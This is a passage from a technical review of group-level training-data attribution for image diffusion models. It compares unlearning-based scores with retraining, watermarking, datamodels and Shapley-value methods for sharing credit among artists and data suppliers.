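In practice, GUDA also departs from the derivation. It leaves out the ratio and averages over only the ten nearest retained images, measured by pixel distance. It trains for 20 passes through the data instead of 2,400 and applies the forget loss only at fairly high noise levels. Agreement with retraining was almost the same with anywhere from 1 to 50 neighbours. At moderate noise levels, this is probably because the nearest image gets nearly all the weight.

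The preserve loss may be a more serious departure. It trains the model to keep its original predictions on retained images, which the group helped shape. Suppose photographs of horses helped a generator learn to draw deer legs. A model retrained without horses would draw deer slightly worse, but the preserve loss works against this change in the unlearned model. GUDA should therefore tend to underestimate a group's influence on pictures that resemble other groups. Murata and colleagues acknowledge that the preserve loss introduces a bias, which they accept in return for more stable unlearning.

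An advantage of starting from the full model is that the unlearned model keeps much of the original's weights, and with them most of the effects of chance in its training, whereas a retrained model differs from the original partly by chance. This arguably makes the unlearned model the better comparison for an artist who objects to a picture from one specific generator. It also means that GUDA and the retrained reference could disagree even if the unlearning worked perfectly.

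The result depends on the unlearning method. Murata and colleagues also tried ESD, an earlier method for erasing concepts from image generators, with the same preserve loss. Its results agreed with retraining noticeably less often. ESD is designed to stop a model from producing a concept, which doesn't necessarily make it behave like a model that never learned the concept.

### Prompts that no longer occur

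The derivation fails for text-to-image models. Without prompts, any noisy image has some chance, however small, of having come from a retained image, so the average $\bar\varepsilon_t(x_t)$ always exists. With prompts, the average must be taken over retained images that have the same prompt. If we remove the Cubist images, no retained image has a prompt describing a Cubist cat, so the average for that prompt is undefined. A retrained model would still produce an output for such a prompt, but its training objective doesn't determine what that output would be.

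Murata and colleagues therefore replace the prompt with one that still occurs, which they call an anchor. They keep the content and swap in the descriptors of a retained style. In one of their examples, a prompt for the sea in the style "Abstractionism" becomes a prompt for the sea with the words "grayscale, sketchy, soft shading", which belong to the style "Artist Sketch". The forget loss becomes

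$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_f)-\varepsilon_{\theta^{\text{full}}}(x_t,t,c_a)\rVert^2$$

where $c_f$ is the original prompt and $c_a$ the anchor. The noisy image $x_t$ is the same on both sides. Given a noisy Cubist cat and its own prompt, the model learns to predict what the full model would predict if the prompt asked for a sketch of a cat.

The prompts describe the styles without naming them. A vision-language model described images from each style, and Murata and colleagues kept five descriptors per style, favouring those that few other styles share. Each prompt uses three of the five. A prompt for a Cubist cat might ask for an artwork of cats with "minimalistic", "cracked" and "geometric patterned background". Some styles share descriptors, such as "energetic" for Abstractionism and Crayon. So removing a style doesn't remove all the words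 in its prompts, which makes the mismatch milder than it would be with style names.

To choose the replacement style, the method compares the CLIP embeddings of the descriptors. If $e_f$ is the embedding for the removed style's descriptors and $e_s$ the one for retained style $s$, the probability of choosing $s$ is

$$\pi_s=0.9\,\frac{\exp(2\,e_f^\top e_s)}{\sum_{s'}\exp(2\,e_f^\top e_{s'})}+\frac{0.1}{\text{number of retained styles}}$$

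Murata and colleagues compared this with choosing a retained style uniformly at random and with simply deleting the style descriptors. They used 320 pictures and 16 styles, and judged each version by how well it matched the retrained reference:

| Anchor | Same top style | Overlap of the top three | Rank correlation over all 16 styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar retained style | 45.6% | 40.5% | 0.239 |
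| Random retained style | 44.7% | 33.2% | 0.104 |
| No style descriptors | 40.0% | 33.1% | 0.118 |

Choosing a similar style instead of a random one changed the top style's agreement by only three pictures out of 320, but it helped more with the rest of the ranking. Even that improvement is somewhat surprising, because the formula favours similar styles only weakly. If one style's similarity to the removed style is 0.3 higher than another's, the first term makes it only about 1.8 times as likely to be chosen.

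The anchor makes the target well defined, but it doesn't restore the link to retraining, because the target comes from the full model, which was trained on Cubist images. When there is little noise, that model can still detect the Cubist style in $x_t$ and may preserve some of it despite the new prompt. Support for using the method with prompts must therefore come from experiments that test how well it matches retraining.

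### Cost and number of groups

Murata and colleagues timed the methods on a single H100 chip. They scored 2,048 pictures against ten classes for CIFAR-10 and 320 pictures against 16 styles for UnlearnCanvas. These are the times in hours:

| Method | CIFAR-10, preparation | CIFAR-10, scoring | UnlearnCanvas, preparation | UnlearnCanvas, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 206.9 | 0.9 | 43.3 | 2.9 |
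| GUDA | 1.1 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| DAS | 28.8 | 6.6 | not tested | not tested |
| D-TRAK | 23.7 | 6.8 | not tested | not tested |
| TRAK | 24.3 | 6.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | not tested | not tested | 2.4 | 156.2 |

In total, GUDA took about 2 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 208 for retraining, and 9 hours on UnlearnCanvas, compared with 46 for retraining. The saving is smaller on UnlearnCanvas because each retrained model starts from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trains for only 10,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for unlearning.

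GUDA's running time grows with the number of groups. Unlearning one style took about 27 minutes, and computing the ELBO of one picture under one model took about a second. At those rates, unlearning 10,000 artists would take 190 days on one chip, and scoring each picture would then take about three hours. GUDA is therefore practical for dozens of styles, but probably not for every artist in a large training set. We could use CLIP to pick a few likely groups and unlearn only those, but we might miss an influential group that doesn't resemble the picture.

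A fair comparison with retraining also requires models to train for equally long. A full CIFAR-10 model would normally see more images per pass than a model trained on nine classes, so Murata and colleagues left one random class out of each pass when they trained the full model. This gave all the models the same number of updates.

GUDA assumes that every training image belongs to exactly one group. The formula for a single score only requires splitting the training images into those removed and the rest, so we could in principle compute one score for Cubism and another for cats. But Cubist images of cats would count towards both, so the two scores would no longer describe separate parts of the training data. For models that take prompts, removing all cats would also require a new kind of anchor that keeps the style and changes the content.

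### Watermarking groups before training

ProMark marks each group's images before training instead of estimating influence afterward. Asnani and colleagues give each group its own 160-bit sequence, convert it into a faint pattern, and add that pattern to all the group's images. The generator trains on the marked images and learns to add the right pattern to the images it generates. A decoder then reads the bits from a generated image, and ProMark credits the group whose sequence matches best. This requires no further models and no gradients.

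The researchers trained a generator on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and had it generate pictures of each class. The decoder found the requested class's mark in 87% of the pictures, while CLIP similarity identified the class for 41%. With 65,536 groups of only 24 stock images each, the decoder found the right mark in 82% of marked images held out from training. ProMark can also handle two overlapping sets of groups by putting one mark in each half of an image. For artworks labelled by both medium and content, it recovered both labels 85% of the time.

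Asnani and colleagues call this causal attribution, but one of their experiments casts doubt on the term. When they trained the generator on marked images without an added loss that rewards it for producing the correct bits, accuracy fell from 100% to 2%. The generator has therefore learned to label its pictures by group, as a classifier would. A mark shows which group the generator associates with a picture, but the generator might have made much the same picture without training on that group. If two agencies supply near-identical photographs of the lighthouse, removing either agency's photographs changes almost nothing, yet a generated lighthouse may well carry one agency's mark.

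*TokenTrace* (2026) instead slightly changes the starting noise and the part of the prompt that names a concept, so that a decoder can later recover the concept from the image. It aims to separate concepts that occupy the same part of an image, such as an object and its style, which ProMark's division into halves cannot do. But because the mark enters through the prompt, it records what someone asked for and does not identify the training images that influenced the result.

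Watermarks also have practical drawbacks. They made the ImageNet generator's pictures somewhat less realistic, with a standard measure of distance from real images rising from 13.3 to 17.6. The groups must be fixed in advance, and an existing generator needs further training on marked images before its pictures carry the marks. Asnani and colleagues leave open how to add new groups later, which would matter to an artist whose work had not been marked.

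## How well can agreement with retrained models be measured?

The usual way to check a group score that takes little compute is to retrain the model without each group and see whether retraining picks out the same groups. Murata and colleagues did this for GUDA, their unlearning method, and for several competing methods. The most influential class according to GUDA matched the one found by retraining for 72.7% of generated CIFAR-10 images. To judge that figure, we need to know how often a random guess would match and how often a second set of retrained models would agree with the first.

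### The comparison

On CIFAR-10, Murata and colleagues trained eleven diffusion models from scratch, one on all ten classes and ten that each left out one class. They used the full model to generate 2,048 images without prompts. For each image, the reference ranking from retraining orders the classes by how much the image's ELBO falls when a class is left out. The full model's ELBO is the same in all ten scores, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and the class ranked first is the one for which the model trained without it gives the image the lowest ELBO.

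On UnlearnCanvas, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all 60 styles, then repeated the fine-tuning 16 times, each time leaving out one of the first 16 styles in alphabetical order. The full model generated 20 pictures for each of these 16 styles, 320 in all. This reference covers only what the fine-tuning added, and it can't identify any of the other 44 styles as the most important, even if one of them was.

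Top-1 agreement is the share of images for which a method and the retrained reference name the same group as most influential. The Spearman correlation compares their complete rankings and gives every position equal weight:

| Method | CIFAR-10, Top-1 | CIFAR-10, Spearman | UnlearnCanvas, Top-1 | UnlearnCanvas, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 0.265 | 45.6% | 0.239 |
| DAS, averaged by class | 71.6% | 0.267 | not tested | not tested |
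| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 0.246 | 33.8% | 0.117 |
| GUDA with ESD unlearning | 61.9% | 0.241 | not tested | not tested |
| D-TRAK, summed by class | 60.9% | 0.258 | not tested | not tested |
| TRAK, summed by class | 11.8% | 0.030 | not tested | not tested |
| Unlearning the picture (Wang and colleagues) | not tested | not tested | 4.7% | 0.147 |
| Random guessing | 10% | 0 | 6.25% | 0 |

If we treat the images as independent, a Top-1 figure near 72% has a standard error of about one percentage point. GUDA leads DAS by 1.1 points, or about 22 images, so the two are practically tied on CIFAR-10, although GUDA takes far less computation. Its lead over CLIP is clearer, at 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 146 images to 108 on UnlearnCanvas. Murata and colleagues did not run DAS, the closest competitor, on UnlearnCanvas, which is the harder test.

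Two simple baselines are also missing. The first is an ordinary classifier, which might often match the reference because a generated horse presumably depends more on the horses in the training set than on any other class. The second, for UnlearnCanvas, is to pick the style whose descriptors appear in the prompt. Murata and colleagues don't report how often that style matches the reference, so GUDA's 45.6% might be better or worse than this baseline.

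### What random guessing scores

Murata and colleagues care most about the top of the ranking, since that is what someone paying artists or checking copyright would look at. Apart from Top-1, they report four measures that emphasise it. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by the position of the reference's top group in the method's ranking. Top-3 overlap is the share of the reference's top three groups that are also in the method's top three. Rank-biased overlap adds up the shares at every depth, with weights that shrink by a tenth at each step down. On this measure, even identical rankings score 0.65 with ten groups and 0.81 with sixteen, rather than 1.

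The last measure, NDCG@3, gives each group a relevance from the reference ranking. With $N$ groups, the top group has relevance $N$ and the bottom group has 1. We then look up the relevance of the three groups the method ranks highest:

$$\text{DCG@3}=\sum_{r=1}^{3}\frac{2^{\text{rel}(r)}-1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Dividing by the value for a perfect ranking gives NDCG@3.

Murata and colleagues give a chance level only for Top-1 on CIFAR-10. The others here are our own calculations from their formulas, assuming a method that ranks the groups at random:

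| Measure | Chance, 10 classes | GUDA, CIFAR-10 | Chance, 16 styles | GUDA, UnlearnCanvas | Unlearning the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 0.10 | 0.727 | 0.06 | 0.456 | 0.047 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.29 | 0.798 | 0.21 | 0.582 | 0.214 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.19 | 0.405 | 0.249 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.30 | 0.423 | 0.32 | 0.446 | 0.355 |
| NDCG@3 | 0.29 | 0.677 | 0.18 | 0.734 | 0.588 |

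The last row doesn't fit the others. Unlearning the picture did no better than chance on Top-1 and mean reciprocal rank, yet its NDCG@3 is 0.588, three times the chance level. Given the other scores in its column, the printed formula could produce at most about 0.43. Replacing $2^{\text{rel}}-1$ with the relevance itself raises chance to 0.56, which would make 0.588 a typical score for a nearly random ranking. The UnlearnCanvas figures therefore probably come from this linear version. The CIFAR-10 figures fit the printed formula, because TRAK, which was close to chance on everything, scored 0.317 there, far below the 0.60 that the linear version would give for chance.

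Measured from chance, GUDA covered 54% of the distance to a perfect NDCG@3 on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on the styles in UnlearnCanvas, assuming linear gains for the latter. Its raw NDCG@3 is higher on UnlearnCanvas, so adjusting for chance reverses the comparison between the two experiments. The adjustment doesn't change the ranking of the methods within each experiment.

The Spearman correlations look low next to the Top-1 figures, but by our calculation, a method that always ranked the right class first and put the other nine in random order would average only 0.27. GUDA, DAS and D-TRAK all score about 0.27 while getting the top class wrong in 27% to 39% of cases, so their rankings must contain some information about the other classes, but not much. On UnlearnCanvas, a method that always ranked the right style first and ordered the rest randomly would average 0.18. GUDA scores higher, at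 0.239, even though it ranks the right style first less than half the time.

### A second set of retrained models

For each group, Murata and colleagues trained one model without that group, using a single seed. If the model trained without ships happened to turn out slightly worse than the rest, it would give most images a lower ELBO, and ships would move up the ranking for all of those images. Vary and colleagues make the same point about attribution evaluations in general, noting that errors are correlated across test images because the same training run is used for all of them. Generating more images would therefore shrink the one-percentage-point standard error but would not remove this source of error.

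Such errors should matter little when a class has a large effect, as horses presumably do on a picture of a horse. They matter more for lower-ranked classes, whose effects are small and close together. This may partly explain why every method's Spearman correlation is low.

A method could also score well on them for the wrong reason. If the reference tends to put certain styles near the top for every picture, a method that does the same will have a positive correlation even if it ignores the picture. That might be why unlearning the picture has a higher Spearman correlation than CLIP on UnlearnCanvas (0.147 to 0.117) even though its Top-1 is at chance. One way to check would be to score a baseline that gives every picture the same ranking, taken from the reference's average over other pictures.

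The best evidence on repeated retraining comes from Briq and colleagues' face generator, where two rounds of retraining agreed on the most influential of twelve clusters only 25% of the time. I expect CIFAR-10 to be more stable, because its classes look much less alike than clusters of faces. Repeating the retraining for both datasets would take about 250 hours on one chip, and would be worth doing because the agreement between the two sets of retrained models would help us interpret all the other results. If the two sets gave the same top class for 75% of images, GUDA would be about as good as retraining once more, but if they agreed on 95%, it would be much worse.

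*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) uses repeated retraining to test its attribution scores on part of ArtBench, a collection of paintings sorted by style. The researchers removed either the highest-scoring images or an equal share of random ones, and retrained repeatedly in both cases. Removing the high-scoring images changed the resulting models systematically, beyond the ordinary variation between runs. This shows that the scores identify images that matter as a set, but it doesn't test whether the scores rank several styles in the right order.

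### Regrouped images and a different measure

Murata and colleagues trained a second set of CIFAR-10 models for a test in which they moved 5% of each class's images to other classes. Top-1 agreement fell by 5.6 points for CLIP, 5.4 for GUDA, 5.0 for DAS and 2.8 for D-TRAK. The order of the methods stayed the same, with GUDA at 67.3% and DAS at 66.6%.

The most obvious explanation for the change is that wrong memberships make groups harder to tell apart, but chance may also account for some of it, because the new reference came from new training runs. Comparing the top classes of the old and new references would give a lower bound on how stable the reference is, but Murata and colleagues don't report this comparison.

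They also replaced the ELBO with an estimate of the actual log-probability, using the same retrained models. The estimate involves random numbers of its own. A first attempt was so noisy that some effects changed sign, so they gave all the models the same random numbers and averaged over five seeds:

| Method | Top-1, ELBO | Top-1, log-probability | Spearman, ELBO | Spearman, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
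| GUDA | 72.7% | 64.5% | 0.265 | 0.187 |
| DAS | 71.6% | 63.9% | 0.267 | 0.236 |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 58.8% | 0.246 | 0.204 |
| GUDA with ESD | 61.9% | 54.4% | 0.241 | 0.198 |
| D-TRAK | 60.9% | 56.6% | 0.258 | 0.260 |
| TRAK | 11.8% | 11.2% | 0.030 | 0.057 |

GUDA and DAS are still nearly tied for first place in Top-1, but across the full ranking D-TRAK comes first and GUDA drops from second to second-last. GUDA has an advantage under the ELBO because its scores are also ELBO differences, computed with the same noise levels as the reference.

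The ELBO and log-probability versions of the reference have the same top class for only 68.3% of images. GUDA agrees with the ELBO version more often than that. A method that agreed with the ELBO version for 80% of images might therefore be better at predicting the ELBO without being better at finding the class that most raised the image's probability. We also can't treat the log-probability version as ground truth, because its estimates are noisy and the models behind them come from single training runs.

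### Tuning with the answers available

The scores depend heavily on settings that the researchers could choose by looking at the retrained reference models. DAS uses regularisation to keep its matrix inverse stable. Its Top-1 agreement was 71.6% at a regularisation strength of 0.01, the value in the main comparison, but 29.3% at 0.1. GUDA scored 61.0% after 10 passes of unlearning and 72.7% after 20. With a tenth of the usual weight on the forget loss, it scored 52.0%. These differences are much larger than the gap between the two methods.

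Someone who wants to avoid retraining won't have retrained models to tune against. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) raises this objection to retraining-based measures in general, arguing that they require far too much computation for choosing settings in practice. The same settings might work well on a new generator, and both methods were fairly stable near their best values. But the main comparison shows how well the methods perform when well tuned, and Murata and colleagues appear to have tuned and tested on the same images. A fairer test would choose the settings on some classes or images and report the scores on others.

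### Datamodels

Most work on attribution uses a different kind of retrained reference, in which images are left out at random. This approach goes back to *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022). A datamodel predicts how a network would behave on one test image if it were trained on a given subset of the training set. Its input is a list of which training images are in the subset, not the images themselves.

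To build datamodels for CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. For each test image and classifier, they recorded the margin, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. They then fitted a linear prediction of the margin:

$$\hat f(S)=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

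Here $S$ is the set of training images used and $\theta_i$ is the score of image $i$. A penalty on the size of the scores sets many of them to zero, which assumes that most training images have no effect on a given test image. Training one classifier took 17 seconds on an A100 chip, so training all of them would take 59 days on one chip. The same classifiers are used for every test image.

The predictions were remarkably accurate. On new random halves, they correlated with the actual average margins at more than 0.99.

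### The linear datamodeling score

Training hundreds of thousands of networks is rarely possible, but a few hundred are enough to test scores that come from somewhere else. Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score for this purpose. We draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, and train a model on each. For a test image with attribution scores $\tau_i$, we compare the models' actual outputs $f(S_j)$ with the sums of the scores:

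$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, and the final score is the average over many test images. According to Park and colleagues, 100 to 500 models give a fairly stable result. They considered it reasonable to add up the scores because nearly all attribution methods are additive, either explicitly or through a first-order approximation.

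Noise in training pulls the score towards zero. If $\lambda$ is the variance from the random seed divided by the variance from the choice of subset, and we average $R$ training runs for each subset, then Vary and colleagues show that

$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The formula is exact for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and a good approximation for Spearman. For their CIFAR-10 classifiers, $\lambda$ was 3.43 for the median test image. At that level, a perfect method would score:

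| Training runs per subset | Score of a perfect method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.92 |

Training on more subsets makes the measured value more precise, but it stays just as far below the true value. The problem was much smaller for two language models that started from pretrained weights, where $\lambda$ was 0.19 and 0.39.

Vary and colleagues correct for noise from the random seed instead of averaging over many runs. They train at least two models on each subset, use the differences between them to estimate the variance from the seed, and subtract its contribution before computing the correlation. On CIFAR-10, two runs per subset with this correction left less bias than averaging 20 runs without it. A second correction removes a bias that the Spearman correlation has when there are few subsets. With this second correction, 32 subsets gave the same accuracy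 as 96 did without it.

We could apply the same idea to group removal by training two models without each group. This would correct the correlations but not Top-1 agreement, for which it is more useful to check how often two references agree.

Zheng and colleagues applied the linear datamodeling score to diffusion models, with three training runs per subset. On images from a CIFAR-10 generator, D-TRAK scored 16.1% and TRAK 10.3%. If their models were as noisy as the classifiers above, a perfect method would still reach 68%, so noise can explain only a small part of these low scores. Either the methods score single images poorly, or adding up those scores can't predict what the generator learns.

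### Random subsets and whole groups

A random half of CIFAR-10 contains about 2,500 horse images, with a standard deviation of 34, so nearly every half has between 2,400 and 2,600. When the linear datamodeling score is computed from models retrained on such halves, it measures whether a method can predict the effect of swapping some horse images for others. It doesn't test predictions about a model trained without any horse images.

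The difference matters in practice. Zheng and colleagues and Murata and colleagues tested three of the same methods on CIFAR-10 generators. Murata and colleagues computed gradients at ten noise levels, so the table uses Zheng and colleagues' results for ten levels too:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Top-1 agreement after removing classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 1.7% | 66.2% |
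| TRAK | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| D-TRAK | 11.1% | 60.9% |

CLIP similarity is the worst of the three at predicting the effect of random subsets but the best at finding the class that matters most. It can detect that a picture shows a horse, which is usually enough to find the class, but it can't identify which horses the model learned from. The two studies used different generators, so small differences in the table mean little, but this reversal is too large to ignore.

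The table also suggests that TRAK may have done so badly with classes because Murata and colleagues tested a weak version of it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, using 100 noise levels instead of ten raised TRAK's score from 2.2% to 10.3%.

*GRASP* (2026), which deals with pretraining data, argues that the sums themselves are unreliable when the data contain duplicates or clusters from one domain. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) give a four-group example of how badly sums can fail. To adapt their example to the Cubist cat, suppose suppliers 1 and 2 provide pictures of cats, suppliers 3 and 4 provide Cubist pictures, and a model can draw a Cubist cat if it has at least one supplier of each kind.

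By symmetry, every supplier has a Shapley value of one quarter. Any two suppliers' values therefore add up to one half, so the sums predict the same result for all six pairs. But only four of the pairs can produce the picture. The two cat suppliers can't produce it together, and neither can the two Cubist suppliers. The Shapley values are correct, but their linear datamodeling score is undefined, because rank correlation can't be computed for a constant prediction.

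Heidari and colleagues found the same loss in real training runs. They trained small language-model-style networks to chain arithmetic steps and divided the training data into eight groups, some of which taught the same step. A datamodel that allowed for interactions predicted the results of unseen combinations of groups with a correlation of 0.74. Reducing this datamodel to one score per group and adding the scores lowered the correlation to 0.39, only slightly better than the 0.34 of a purely linear datamodel. The task was designed to contain strong interactions, so the loss is probably smaller with ordinary image classes.

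Scores fitted to random halves of the training set can identify a small set of images whose removal has a large joint effect. Ilyas and colleagues used such scores to select the training images that most supported a particular prediction. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 selected training images was enough to make the classifier wrong. The scores may still get the size of the effect wrong, and 200 images are a small fraction of a class of 5,000.

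Zheng and colleagues ran a similar check on generators. They removed the 1,000 images with the highest scores, retrained, and generated the pictures again from the same starting noise. On two ArtBench styles, the new pictures had a median CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.77 after removal by D-TRAK scores and 0.84 after removal by TRAK scores, so the images D-TRAK found mattered more. This check tests a set that the method itself picked, not one defined independently, such as the images of an artist or a picture agency.

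The linear datamodeling score could be adapted to groups by training models on random subsets of the classes, with each class kept or dropped as a whole. Unlike removing one class at a time, this would test whether a method can predict the effect of removing several related classes together. Jain, Salman and colleagues trained their source networks this way, on random halves of the ImageNet classes. For a CIFAR-10 generator, training on 100 subsets at 21 hours each would take about 88 days on one chip.

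### Images with a known source

Another approach is to create pictures whose source is known in advance. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* does this by adding images to a generator's training instead of removing them. It fine-tunes a trained generator, Stable Diffusion, on one image or a small set, together with an invented word for the new object or style, and then uses that word in prompts to generate new pictures. A good attribution method should rank the added images above random images from the original training set.

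Fine-tuning a model takes about six minutes, so the researchers could make over 18,000 models and generate more than four million pictures. Of these models, 6,930 each learned a single object from one photograph. Another 11,107 learned styles from small sets of images that users of the art website Behance had grouped together. The remaining 255 each learned from about 12 paintings by one well-known artist, such as Cézanne or Botero.

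The artist sets are close to what group attribution needs. One could score each of the 255 artists as a group for every generated picture and count how often the right artist ranks first. Fine-tuning all 255 models takes about 26 hours, slightly longer than training one of Murata and colleagues' CIFAR-10 generators.

However, the test is easier than real attribution. The added paintings come last in training and have a word of their own, so they probably influence the pictures much more than 12 paintings among billions of images would. The fine-tuned model's pictures are also likely to resemble the added paintings, which favours methods that search for similar images. The researchers trained such methods on part of the benchmark, and the results carried over to sets of 100 to 1,000 unrelated images.

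The benchmark also counts every other training image as a wrong answer. Stable Diffusion had almost certainly already been trained on paintings by Cézanne, and those may have influenced a picture in his style more than the 12 added later. A method that correctly ranked an earlier Cézanne first would be marked down. The researchers acknowledge that the added images are not the only influence and call their ground truth "noisy but informative". The benchmark can show that a method misses an obvious source, but it can't show how influence is divided among artists in the same training set, because each model was trained on only one added artist.

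## What does a group's score mean, and how should groups share credit?

A group can have a large leave-one-group-out score even if removing it doesn't visibly change the image. These scores are also a poor basis for splitting a payment, because the scores of several groups rarely add up to their combined contribution.

### Reading one score

According to Deng and colleagues, people usually take a score's absolute size as the strength of the influence and its sign as the direction, so a negative score means the data worked against the output. Murata and colleagues instead take a negative score to mean that the group had little influence. For an ELBO score, a negative value means the model trained without the group fits the picture better than the full model. This can happen even if nothing is wrong with the group's images. In Murata and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, all models had the same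 number of updates, so a model trained without trucks was trained on each cat image about 11% more often than the full model. Removing the trucks may improve a cat picture's ELBO simply because the model gets more training on cats. With one training run per group, a small negative score may also be due to chance.

The size of the score is hard to interpret because the ELBO is a logarithm summed over the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If removing a group lowers the log-probability by only 0.01 per number, the total falls by about 31, which makes that exact image about 20 trillion times less probable. Yet the model is only slightly worse at removing noise and might still make pictures that nobody could tell from the original.

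Larger groups also tend to score higher. Suppose an agency with 30,000 photographs scores 3 and a photographer with 30 scores 1. The agency had more total influence, but the photographer had over 300 times as much per image. The total matters to someone who might lose the whole collection. The average is more useful for deciding whose pictures to buy more of, though the next picture may well add less than the average one did. Helpful and harmful images can also cancel out, as in the random groups of Ley and colleagues, so a group with a total near zero may still contain influential images.

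A ranking always has a group at the top, even when every effect is tiny. If ten classes score between 0.001 and 0.002, Top-1 agreement counts the highest the same as a class whose removal ruins the picture. One way to check whether the top group matters is to retrain several times, each time removing a random set of images the same size as that group. If the group's score lies within the range of the random sets' scores, there is no good evidence that the picture depends on that group in particular.

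### Images that belong to two groups

Groups can overlap, as styles and subjects do. Suppose a generated image of a Cubist cat depends only on the 20 Cubist cat images in UnlearnCanvas. Removing either the Cubist group or the cat group removes all 20, so each group gets the full score for the same images.

We could avoid this by scoring three separate sets: the 20 Cubist cats, the other 380 Cubist images and the other 1,200 cats (1,180 in other styles and the 20 original photographs). But dividing all 60 styles by object gives 1,200 sets of 20 images, and many would score about zero because similar images remain.

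A group's score also depends on what happens to a shared image when only one of its groups is removed. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, identify artists by names in the captions and keep an image as long as at least one artist named in its caption remains. If two artists made a picture together, removing either one alone leaves it in the training set, so neither gets credit for it. If the picture were instead removed with either artist, both would get full credit, so neither rule divides the credit between them.

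### Substitutes and complements

The same problem arises without shared images. Suppose artists A and B paint so similarly that a generator needs the work of only one of them to make a certain picture. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if a model trained on the work of the artists in $S$ can make the picture, and 0 if it can't. Removing either artist's work leaves $v$ at 1, because the other's remains, so each artist scores 0, even though removing both lowers $v$ to 0. Economists call such contributors substitutes.

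Now suppose the model learns a style from A's work and a subject from B's, and the picture needs both. The two artists are complements. Removing either artist's work lowers the value by 1, so their scores add up to 2, although there is only 1 to share.

The Shapley value, which averages what a contributor adds to $v$ over all orders of joining, avoids both problems. For $n$ contributors it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

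where $N$ is the set of all contributors. With two artists there are only two orders. If either artist suffices, the one who joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. If the picture needs both, the one who joins second adds 1. Each artist comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a value of one half in both cases:

| | Either artist suffices | The picture needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing A | 0 | 1 |
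| Effect of removing B | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two removal scores | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each artist | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For two contributors, if $v$ is zero without either of them, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,v(\{A\})+\tfrac12\,\big[v(\{A,B\})-v(\{B\})\big]$$

This is the average of what A achieves alone and A's removal score. With more contributors, the average also includes every combination in between.

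The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties that seem reasonable for sharing credit. The values add up to the total gain (efficiency). Contributors that always add the same amount get the same value (symmetry), and a contributor that never adds anything gets nothing (null player). If we measure performance as a weighted sum of two metrics, each contributor's value is the same weighted sum of its values under the two metrics (linearity).

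Both pairs of artists have equal Shapley values, so these values don't show whether an artist is replaceable. Someone deciding whether to drop a data source should look at the effect of removing it, even if payments follow the Shapley value.

The exact calculation requires training $2^n$ models, one for each combination of the $n$ contributors. That means 16 models for four painters and 1,024 for ten CIFAR-10 classes. At 21 hours each, training the 1,024 models would take about two and a half years on one chip.

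### Splitting an account

When whole groups are the players, their values depend on how people draw the groups. Suppose artists A and B are interchangeable, so each gets 1/2 of the credit. If B registers as two artists, each with enough work to teach the model the style, any one of the three accounts suffices and each gets 1/3. B's share rises to 2/3 and A's falls to 1/3, although nobody contributed anything new. With ten accounts, B would get 10/11.

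Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. They prove that splitting pays on average if all the data come from the same distribution and learning slows down in a certain way. Let $\delta_s$ be the expected improvement in performance when a training set grows from $s$ to $s+1$ examples. The condition is

$$\delta_s-\delta_{s+1}>\delta_{s+1}-\delta_{s+2}$$

This holds when each extra example adds less than the one before and the decline slows. For example, if performance goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, the improvements are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.125. Learning curves often flatten this way.

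Splitting can also lower B's total credit. Suppose B's work teaches the style only as a whole. If B splits it between two accounts, A gets no credit only when both of B's accounts join before A, which happens in one third of the orders. A therefore gets 2/3 of the credit, and B's two accounts share 1/3.

### Making single images the players

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to compute a Shapley value for every training example and add up the values within each group:

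$$\text{FGSV}(G)=\sum_{i\in G}\text{SV}(i)$$

Faithful Group Shapley Value (FGSV) treats each image as a player, so the boundaries between accounts no longer affect anyone's value. If B moves half of the paintings to another account, the two accounts' values add up to B's original value.

They also prove that no other rule meets their five conditions. Four are group versions of the usual Shapley properties. The fifth, faithfulness, requires a group's value to stay the same when other people regroup their data. Together, the conditions make a group's value the sum of its images' Shapley values. Suppose one group splits into single images. Faithfulness keeps the other groups' values fixed, and efficiency keeps the total fixed, so the values of the single images must add up to the original group's value. Once every group consists of one image, the other four conditions give each image its ordinary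 Shapley value.

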